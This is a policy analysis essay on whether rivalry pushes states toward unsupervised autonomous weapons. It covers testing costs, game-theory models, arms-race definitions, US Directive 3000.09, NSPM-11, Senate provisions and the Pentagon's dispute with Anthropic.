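Reliable autonomy, like most software, has high fixed costs and low unit costs. Spreading $500 million of development over 10,000 weapons adds $50,000 to each, while spreading it over a million adds $500. A country with a small army can hardly justify the expense unless it sells the weapon abroad or buys somebody else's. Companies have the same reason to look for more customers. Auterion said Taiwan had adopted the technology in Auterion's Ukrainian kits, and the company expected the contract to lead to more business with NATO and European countries.

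Exports also spread the cost of testing over more buyers, but not all of the test results apply in other countries. A weapon trained to distinguish Russian tanks from Ukrainian cars may do badly in a country with different vehicles, terrain and weather. The buyer would have to repeat many of the trials or rely on results from another war.

The most worrying incentive is to test less. Testing is expensive and delays the weapon, and its benefit is preventing accidents. Under the Ukrainian pricing rules, a manufacturer that pays for thousands of extra trials as part of its research can't formally recover the cost. It also competes with companies that can quote an impressive hit rate without independent data to support it.

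Militaries have overridden test results before when demand was urgent. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the US Air Force deployed the Predator drone even though it had failed its operational tests. That may well have been a good decision, since people flew the Predator and could make up for some of its faults, which nobody could do for an unsupervised weapon. In his letter, Gallego worried that the White House's 90-day deadline for revising the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons would shorten testing, but he did not report that it had.

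A state that saves on testing doesn't always pay for the resulting mistakes. It bears the loss if its weapon destroys one of its own aircraft, but it may pay little or nothing if the weapon kills a family in another country, which leaves its own break-even point at 100,000 missions.

### Whether high cost slows a race

Cost has sometimes stopped the development of autonomous weapons. The US Navy abandoned plans for a carrier-based drone that could scout and strike, and retired the X-47B, an experimental aircraft that had already flown. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Navy cited its limited budget and preferred to buy more crewed fighters. How much the budget explains the decision is unclear. Cummings thought organisational and cultural resistance hindered military autonomy as much as cost and technical problems did. She noted that the F-22, a crewed fighter, cost $68,362 an hour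 to fly and the Predator drone only $3,679, yet the Air Force was considering building more F-22s instead of investing in more drones. The two aircraft are not interchangeable, but a service that cared only about cost would probably have bought more drones.

In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen expected that for at least two decades, tight budgets would mostly limit autonomy in expensive weapons to upgrades of existing models. That forecast already looks doubtful, since the US Air Force's new jet-powered drones flew eight years later.

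The opposite claim is that development costs intensify an arms race, because governments don't like to abandon something they have paid for. Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, meaning money that can't be recovered. But even a government that follows this advice can find it worthwhile to continue, because past spending reduces how much is left to spend. If a government has already spent $400 million of the $500 million, it needs about 33,000 missions, rather than 167,000, to recoup the rest at a saving of $3,000 each. Companies and politicians with jobs at stake will also tend to argue for continuing.

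This argument is plausible but a fairly weak explanation for removing supervisors. The Navy gave up on its drone after paying for an aircraft that worked. Much of what a state buys during development, such as better cameras, labelled images and recognition software, is just as useful in a weapon that waits for an operator's approval, so a government can use its investment and still keep the operator.

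Only reliable autonomy is expensive, which weakens the claim that high costs restrain an arms race. A state that requires 30,000 trials without a failure before it deploys an unsupervised weapon faces years of work and very high costs, and may well keep the supervisor. Without that requirement, a state can put a module costing $70 or $100 on a drone and let the software choose targets. High costs are therefore likely to hold back the more careful states most, unless buyers or governments require proof of reliability from everyone.

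## Why fear of a rival favours full autonomy

A careful state may decide to keep its weapons' human operators because proving an unsupervised weapon reliable would cost too much. It might change its mind if it thinks a less careful rival is about to remove its own operators. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when that fear is a good reason to follow the rival.

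### Two simple games

Suppose two states each choose supervised or fully autonomous weapons without knowing what the other will choose. Each state scores every outcome by how well it would fare, counting both its military strength and the damage from its own weapons' mistakes. The scores below are invented, and the first number in each pair is state A's.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
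|---|---|---|
| Both supervised | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only A autonomous | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Only B autonomous | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Both autonomous | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better with fully autonomous weapons whatever state B does. If B keeps its weapons supervised, A gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and if B chooses full autonomy, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same payoffs, so both choose full autonomy and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by keeping their weapons supervised. Trust doesn't help, because each state gains from full autonomy even when it is certain that the other will keep its weapons supervised.

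In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, explains that both sides could end up worse off if they automate to gain speed, because neither ends up faster than the other and both have less control over how far a war spreads and when it stops. He compares this to automated share trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but nobody can impose such a halt on a war. Scharre also mentions poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly out of fear of French research. It increased the suffering on both sides without giving either much of an advantage.

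In the assurance game, a state that automates alone gets 3, less than the 4 it gets if both keep supervision, perhaps because its weapons make serious mistakes or it expects its rival to retaliate. Each state therefore prefers to keep supervision as long as the other does. If *p* is the probability that B keeps its weapons supervised, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from supervised weapons and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from autonomous ones. These are equal when *p* is one half, so A should keep its weapons supervised if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same.

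The threshold depends heavily on the payoff from automating alone. If that payoff is 3.5 instead of 3, A needs to be two-thirds sure that B will choose supervised weapons, and at 3.9 it needs to be 91% sure. Above 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

An outsider who sees two states field fully autonomous weapons can't tell whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because mistrust produces the same result in an assurance game. Reassurance could persuade both states to change course in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma something would have to change what each state stands to gain or lose from each choice.

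### Which game fits which weapons

Neither game fits the guns that defend ships against missiles. A navy gains from automating them whatever its rival does, and it loses little when the rival does the same, because a gun that only shoots at incoming missiles doesn't threaten a distant port.

The prisoner's dilemma better fits groups of armed drones that fight each other. A side that waits ten seconds for human approval may lose most of its drones before they fire, but if neither side waits, neither gains an advantage.

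For attacks on trucks and fuel depots, where operators usually have time to approve a target, the assurance game seems to fit better. The only state to keep supervision is then at much less of a disadvantage than its score of 0 implies. If that score were 0.5 in the assurance game, A would need to be only one-third sure of B's restraint to keep its own supervisors, and if it were above 1, A would do better to keep them whatever B did.

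It is harder to say whether full autonomy or supervision works better against mobile launchers protected by wide-area jamming, because that depends on how often operators lose the link before they can choose a target.

Real states also have more than two options. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that lawmakers need to ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is. A state that fears a rival's unsupervised drones could let its own drones attack without approval but keep an operator who can cancel the attack, or it could allow full autonomy only against other drones. These options make the choice less stark than in either game, though both sides could still reach full autonomy through a series of small steps.

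Governments' behaviour doesn't settle which game they think they are in. In *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, Le Poidevin (November 2026) reported for Reuters that the two countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. In both games, each state prefers mutual supervision to mutual autonomy, which gives it a reason to want such talks. The US and Russia may oppose them because they doubt that others would keep an agreement, or because they don't mind a world in which both sides have autonomous weapons.

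### Trading safety for speed

States can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

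A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, which gives

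*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that information can increase the risk of disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of the runner-up, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

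The paper says its model can apply to other technology races in which reaching the goal first is a large advantage. Some of it applies to weapons. A state that skips 600 days of trials gets its weapon 600 days earlier, and it is more likely to skip them if it hates its rival. States at war may even have an enmity above 1, meaning they would accept a disaster to prevent the other side's success, but the paper omits that case.

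The model's winner-takes-all prize fits autonomous weapons poorly. The first army with a working autonomous drone doesn't immediately win the war, and its enemy can capture one and copy the hardware. States therefore have less reason to cut safety than the model's teams do. But a disaster in the model hurts every team equally, whereas a state may suffer little when its weapon kills foreign civilians. The model also counts only the winner's accidents, although any state with a badly tested weapon can have one. If five states each had an independent 10% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one would be 41%. The model is therefore more useful for showing that enmity and extra competitors can reduce safety than for its percentages.

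### A leading state that insists on human control

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), a NATO-published study from the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates 30 years of rivalry between a leading state and a rising one. The leading state starts with a bigger economy and with more and better autonomous systems, but the rising state's economy grows faster. Each state builds more systems when it thinks its margin over the other is too small. The leading state also insists on more human control.

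The simulation ran 5,000 times with different assumptions about costs, reaction times and other factors. It counted an arms race whenever a state's defence spending rose by more than 50% in five years. This happened in about 40% of the runs, not in "most" of them as stated in the paper's abstract. The winner was the state whose fleet had the higher total effectiveness at the end, calculated as the number of systems times their average effectiveness.

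| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Leader wins if there is a race | Leader wins if there is no race | Leader wins overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Both states cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Leader obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |

Under the cap, a system may act only after a person approves. Agreeing to it lowers the leader's overall share of wins only slightly, from about 40% to 38%. The leader's share of wins in arms races falls much more, from 26% to 12%, but the cap also makes races rarer.

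In the last row, the leader cuts off its rival's access to chips, lures away its scientists, or turns public opinion against its weapons. The study leaves out what this would cost and how the rest of the world would react.

Wilmes and van Waas found that the rising state tended to win when the leader needed more people to operate its systems. They suggest that a leader might reconsider ethical standards that seriously hold it back. However, their model represents human control only as extra operators and longer training, and leaves out benefits such as fewer attacks on friendly vehicles, so supervision could hardly help a state win. The result shows that an expensive safeguard can be a burden in a long competition, though that burden would matter less if one operator could supervise several drones.

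The simulation also leaves out war, diplomacy and alliances. Its runs aren't equally likely, so the 40% is not an estimate of how likely an arms race is in reality.

### Whether unreliable weapons are worth having

One objection to these models is that nobody gains from a weapon that doesn't work. Scharre agrees that militaries have strong reasons to want weapons they can trust and control. If mistakes by autonomous weapons lower their owner's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma above by a further 1.5 points on average, automating alone yields 2.5 instead of 4, and mutual autonomy yields −0.5 instead of 1. Supervision is then better whatever the rival does, as it is for any further loss above 1 point.

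But a state counts only the harms that it suffers or cares about. Any commander would consider a drone that often misses tanks or attacks its own side a bad weapon, but a ruthless government may be satisfied with one that hits tanks reliably and sometimes hits a civilian bus. The reply therefore works much better for the first kind of unreliability than for the second.

Militaries are also used to accidents. Scharre notes that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. A commander who accepts such losses in training may accept a weapon that sometimes goes wrong, especially in wartime.

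Speed may also make up for poor decisions. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if rivals used "Terminators" that decided faster than people, even if they decided badly. The worry is reasonable for drones that fight each other at close range, but not for an attack on a fuel depot, where speed does not make up for mistakes.

### Services, companies and prestige

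The games treat a state as a single person with one set of preferences. In practice, armed services compete for the same budget, companies want contracts, and leaders like to show off new weapons. Any of these can speed up a weapon's development even without a foreign threat.

Scharre's best example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people, 19 of them in a crash caused by a dangerous airflow effect. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of that effect. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline for the lack of testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from an idea to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, so a slow bureaucracy can evidently still rush the testing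 that matters for safety.

Leaders' wishes may have the same effect. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Scharre worried that Chinese officers would deploy a drone with a high failure rate if President Xi Jinping told them to. He gave no example of this happening.

Domestic interests can also slow the adoption of military technology. Scharre recalled that the cavalry was not keen on tanks. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks in the American military's adoption of AI. If the armed forces take years to adopt a technology they already have, a rival's lead of a few months in the laboratory matters little.

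These motives better explain why states buy weapons early or in large numbers than why they would remove the operator. A company can make just as much money from a supervised drone, and a leader can display one in a parade. Still, when domestic pressure leads a state to rush a weapon, a rival's promise of restraint won't slow it down.

### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for competition in military AI. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more comparable states must raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%. Scharre cited an estimate that AI research made up about 0.7% of the US defence budget in 2020. In the 2025 interview he put the share at about 1% and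 said this was still clearly not an arms race.

His test differs slightly from Wallace's, because a state's total military spending can grow fast while AI remains a small share of it, or grow slowly while AI becomes a large share. On total spending, the evidence up to 2025 mostly supports Scharre. Business Standard's *The P5 lead the race* reports that American military spending rose by 11% between 2016 and 2025, or only a little over 1% a year. German spending rose by 118%, or about 9% a year, but hardly because of a race with one rival in autonomous weapons.

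If Congress approved all $1.5 trillion of the American request for 2027, spending would rise by 42% in a year, far above Wallace's threshold. Without the $350 billion that was to come from a reconciliation bill, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, just under the threshold. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group would get about 3.6% of the full request, several times the AI share that Scharre cited, though much of that money would buy ordinary drones.

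Wallace's definition also requires a second state to be doing the same. Miele's *IA militare e droni* (2026) describes China's spending on military AI as opaque, so outsiders can't tell whether China meets this requirement. Later spending has therefore weakened Scharre's argument that the sums are too small for an arms race, but it hasn't shown that there is one in his sense.

There is some direct evidence of states reacting to each other. Harici, a Turkish news site, cites a New York Times report that the American company Anduril began making AI-supported drones in February 2026, three months ahead of schedule, in response to similar systems in a Chinese parade. This supports the idea of a race to produce drones sooner, but doesn't show that anyone removed an operator to keep up.

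Others use the term "arms race" more loosely. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*, a 2015 commentary by a drafter of an open letter against AI weapons, applies it to any build-up in which rivals respond to each other, with no spending threshold. The writer expected cheap computers to spread autonomous weapons widely, which would make such a race harder to see in national budgets than a race to build battleships. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicts many AI arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China.

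The term "arms race" matters partly because of how politicians use it. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) calls declarations of an arms race mostly rhetoric, often used to press for more spending. Scharre worries more that such talk encourages states to cut testing short. He prefers the term "security dilemma", in which a state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. He accepts that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" on safety, so he disagrees less with people who warn of an arms race than his choice of term suggests. Defining an arms race by spending would also miss any race to remove human supervision.

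### Not knowing what a rival's software does

A satellite can photograph a rival's ships and aircraft, but not the software that controls whether a drone waits for human approval. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that states might have no good way to compare their swarming software with a rival's except by fighting. Even a captured drone shows only how its owner had set it up when it was captured.

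Assuming the worst can be a sensible response to this. In the assurance game above, a state loses 1 point by wrongly trusting a rival (it gets 0 instead of 1) and 1 point by wrongly distrusting one (3 instead of 4). But if being the only supervised side could mean losing a war, 0 is much too high a score for that outcome. If the score is −10 instead, keeping human supervisors is the better choice only if the state is more than about 92% sure that its rival will keep them too. Hardly any intelligence agency could justifiably be that sure about another country's software.

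Two states that both want restraint can still automate because each doubts that the other trusts it. Suppose the threshold is 50% again, and A thinks there is an 80% chance that B wants to keep its weapons supervised. A also thinks that, if so, B is only 60% likely to trust A enough to do so. A therefore puts the chance that B shows restraint at 48% (0.8 × 0.6), which is below the threshold, so A automates. If B makes the same calculation, both get 1 instead of 4.

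Mistakes about a rival's numbers can also compound. Wilmes and van Waas assume that each state over- or underestimates the other by around 25%, and they found that larger errors made states more eager to build. In an invented example, two states have 1,000 drones each, and each wants only to match the other but overestimates its stock by 25%. The first builds up to 1,250, and the second responds by building up to about 1,560. After each has done this twice, the second has about 2,440.

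This need not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that teams are safer when they know less about who is ahead. The uncertainty here is about whether the rival keeps its operators. A state could become more careful after learning that its rival's drones all wait for approval, even if learning that the rival is only a month behind could make it less careful.

Some worst-case beliefs about particular countries may be wrong. Scharre has often heard in Washington that China will automate more readily because an authoritarian government doesn't trust its own people. The serving and former Chinese officers he has talked to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it, or to be "above the loop" in some translations. This is weak evidence, since officers who meet foreign experts may be unusual or may be saying what their government wants outsiders to hear. But there is also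 little public evidence that China will remove human supervision, and acting on that belief could give Chinese planners a reason to do so. CNAS (2019) describes this as a greater danger than falling behind in AI, because the perception of a race could lead every country to rush unsafe systems into use.

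## How governments have changed their rules on human control

If fear of rivals is pushing states towards full autonomy, their rules on human control should be getting looser, especially after a rival has loosened its own. The United States is the best place to check this, because it publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons and its officials openly discuss the pressure from competitors. In 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the president ordered a new version of the rule, and the Pentagon broke with a supplier that wanted to keep its software out of autonomous weapons. But the rule has apparently not changed yet.

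### How Directive 3000.09 works

Directive 3000.09 applies its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate or when a person must exercise it. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target before launch exercises some judgment, so even a weapon that nobody can call back after launch might meet the standard.

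The U.S. Department of Defense requires tests to show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its link can't receive input, so it would have to break off.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A substantially modified version must go through both steps again. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive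 the senior review but not the legal one.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive still does not ban any particular weapon. Breaking Defense found that the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits.

### What the exemptions reward

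Some weapons don't need the senior review. The table applies the directive's exemptions to a few simple cases.

| Weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected, with no autonomous mode | No |
| The same drone with an autonomous mode added | Yes |
| Gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles and fires unless its operator stops it | No |
| Drone that searches for vehicles and attacks unless its operator cancels | Yes |
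| Drone that searches for vehicles and that nobody can recall | Yes |
| Sentry gun that can choose to fire at people, with an operator watching | Yes |

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons is narrow. It covers local defence against attacks that are urgent or come in large numbers. The weapon may select only "materiel" targets, such as missiles and drones, not people. The exemption also covers weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed ships. These are mostly cases where a person has the least time to decide and the software's task is easiest.

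The exemptions give companies that make attack drones a reason to leave out an autonomous mode. A drone that always waits for an operator to select the target avoids two rounds of review, each by three senior officials. A drone with an autonomous mode needs both rounds and may need them again after a big software update. The directive therefore counteracts the incentives for autonomy that jamming and the cost of operators create.

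However, the exemptions don't encourage companies to give operators of offensive weapons a veto. A drone that hunts vehicles needs the same approvals whether or not its operator can cancel the attack, though reviewers may be more willing to approve the version with a veto. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and legal review, and officials must record why the exemption applies.

It is hard to know how strong this incentive is in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. The Pentagon was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. If reviewers approve nearly everything within weeks, companies have little reason to avoid the review.

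### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

US targeting doctrine describes how the armed forces decide what to attack. The military approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The document isn't classified, but the latest public edition is from 2018. Bloomberg reporters saw the new edition, and NDTV carried their report.

According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, systems in which a person starts each action will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Rivals and speed may require "completely autonomous systems", according to the same chapter.

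A weapon that starts an attack can still be a supervised weapon if a person is monitoring it and has time to stop it. The doctrine presents supervised weapons as the expected next step and completely autonomous ones, which have no supervisor, only as a possibility. It doesn't authorise any particular weapon, so a new drone without a supervisor would still need the senior review.

The same edition warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and an appendix states that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

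A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* went further. In it, an official said that under Directive 3000.09 an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive contains no such requirement, and Phalanx guns can already fire without anyone's approval. The milder statement may be true if switching on a weapon counts as the critical decision, but then it would be equally true of a drone that nobody can recall.

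### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the national security agencies. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. The original directive had been in force for just over ten years before its replacement in 2023.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) justifies faster adoption of AI partly by pointing to competitors. It claims that competitors used AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy". It names no country and gives no examples. Such a belief can lead a state to give up its own restraint, even if the belief is wrong.

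But the memorandum doesn't direct the Pentagon to remove human supervision. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, a drone with no link after launch fails this requirement, because nobody can monitor or correct it during the attack. On a looser reading, engineers could meet it by studying the results and fixing the software before the next flight. The revised directive must be consistent with the memorandum, so the choice between these readings could matter a great deal.

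Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, describes a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz sees more continuity than change and writes that people already expected an update to the directive. *Speed Over Caution* is right about the tone and the deadlines, but Horowitz's view fits the text on autonomous weapons better, because the memorandum orders a new rule without saying what the rule should allow.

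No revised directive seems to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The White House also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so even a published directive might not be the whole policy.

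When the new directive is published, its definitions will deserve as much attention as its wording on human judgment. If they count the swarm that Just Security describes as semi-autonomous while it searches for scattered tanks, weapons of this kind could skip the senior review, even if the Pentagon keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" word for word.

### What Congress asked for

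A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Hegseth six questions about the revision and asked for answers by 26 June. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent attacks on friendly troops, whether allies had heard about autonomous weapons based in or crossing their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. NOTUS reported that he had received no reply by the following week.

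Gallego sees rivals as a reason for caution because they could try to trick badly tested weapons into causing an incident. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that the policy must consider what adversaries are doing, "because we're going to have to be able to respond". Both concerns are reasonable, but they lead to opposite advice about how fast to move.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write much of the directive into law. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill, finished on 10 June, would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the directive does. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft also goes into more detail. Autonomous weapons would have to:

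- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets a person take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Read literally, the bill's requirement for a way to intervene or end an attack would rule out a drone that loses contact after launch. Directive 3000.09 doesn't rule out such drones. That reading may be too strict, since Liang finds that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would consist of.

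The provisions came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted them into the committee's draft. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves more of the details to the department. Congress still appeared to be negotiating the final bill in early December.

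The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A cut that large could leave the office with too few staff to enforce the testing requirement.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, an American AI company, supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks. Its contract barred their use in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

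The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. He was not objecting to military use in general. American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, where it reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, according to NOTUS.

The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Anthropic's technology for "all lawful purposes". The argument for this is that a government, not its contractor, should decide which lawful operations a tool may support, and that soldiers need to know the tool will work when they depend on it. In February and March the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger, and turned to other companies. Liang says such measures had never before been taken against a prominent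 American technology firm.

NSPM-11 then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on or change it significantly without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

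The dispute also went to court, but the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic in November. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated that the company was a national security risk and said it hadn't been hard to stop using its models, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The department still had models from Google and OpenAI, as well as Elon Musk's Grok.

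Nguyen separates the question of who controls a system once the military has it from the question of what the military may lawfully do with it. The White House decided the first in the government's favour. For weapons, it left the second to the revision of Directive 3000.09, which is another reason the missing text matters.

If a human is always in the loop, as the Pentagon says, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would have barely constrained the Pentagon in 2026. Its refusal suggests that it wanted to keep the option of using such weapons later, or that it objected to any supplier setting such terms. The memorandum's broad ban on company control fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, so the dispute is weaker evidence of a planned move to full autonomy than it might seem.

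### How closely the Pentagon follows its own rules

An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives a rare view of how the Pentagon runs its AI projects in practice. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets or process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

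Most of the ten project teams had taken at least some first steps to follow the tenets, which are guidance in a 2021 memo and, unlike the directive, are not binding. But ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The evidence of a staffing problem is clearer. The office that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February, and the GAO thought more hiring unlikely.

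Other safeguards have weakened too. A May review by the Pentagon's inspector general, cited by Military Times, found that the department's programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. A department can reduce its oversight considerably without changing its rule on autonomous weapons.

It can also speed up approvals. In early October, Hegseth issued a memo on defences against drones. Most of these defences, if they were autonomous, would probably fall within the directive's defensive exemption anyway. According to the department's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *United States: Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and lawyers should generally finish their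 reviews within 10 days. Officials must also explain any refusal in writing, but the release mentions no such duty for approvals.

That imbalance gives a cautious official more paperwork than a permissive one. But the memo doesn't change the rules on how troops use these defences or remove human operators. A spokesperson quoted in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) justified the memo by citing the "fast-moving threat" of drones, not a rival's decision to drop human control.

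### How much of the American change is due to rivals

Both of the year's main documents mention rivals, but the public record is more consistent with worry about what rivals might do than with a response to something they had done. The military approved its doctrine in April, and Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June. Ukrainian units first reported shooting down Russia's AI-equipped Molniya drones in late June, and the strike in Zaporizhzhia came in July. American intelligence may have known about such weapons earlier.

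The changes also had other causes. The Joint Staff said the doctrine resulted from a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises and wargames. The memorandum replaced one by President Biden, and its section on suppliers clearly stems from the quarrel with Anthropic.

Michael said in November that the war in Ukraine had caught the United States "flat-footed", and that its stockpile had since grown to about 500,000 drones. He also thought that China was six months to a year behind in AI, and insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level". By this account, other countries' actions justify buying many more drones, but not yet removing their operators. The near-term deadlines that Vincent reported in December for the new Autonomous Warfare Command likewise concern careers, buying powers and the choice of a commander, rather than the removal of operators.

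Competition probably explains much of the language in the American documents and some of the hurry, but no weaker rule on human control has appeared yet.

### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

A 2022 policy on AI from Britain's defence ministry requires weapons that identify, select and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervision in real time or limits that people set beforehand. A munition like Harpy, which searches an area that its users chose, might therefore comply. Britain is reportedly reviewing its requirement for human control, and could tighten it, loosen it or leave it unchanged. The rule is flexible enough that Britain could field weapons with much less supervision without formally changing it.

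China told other governments in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify. To qualify, a weapon would have to be, among other things, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in its effects, and able to learn by itself. The stated policy therefore places few limits on the drones China is likely to build, and outsiders know very little about how its forces would use them.

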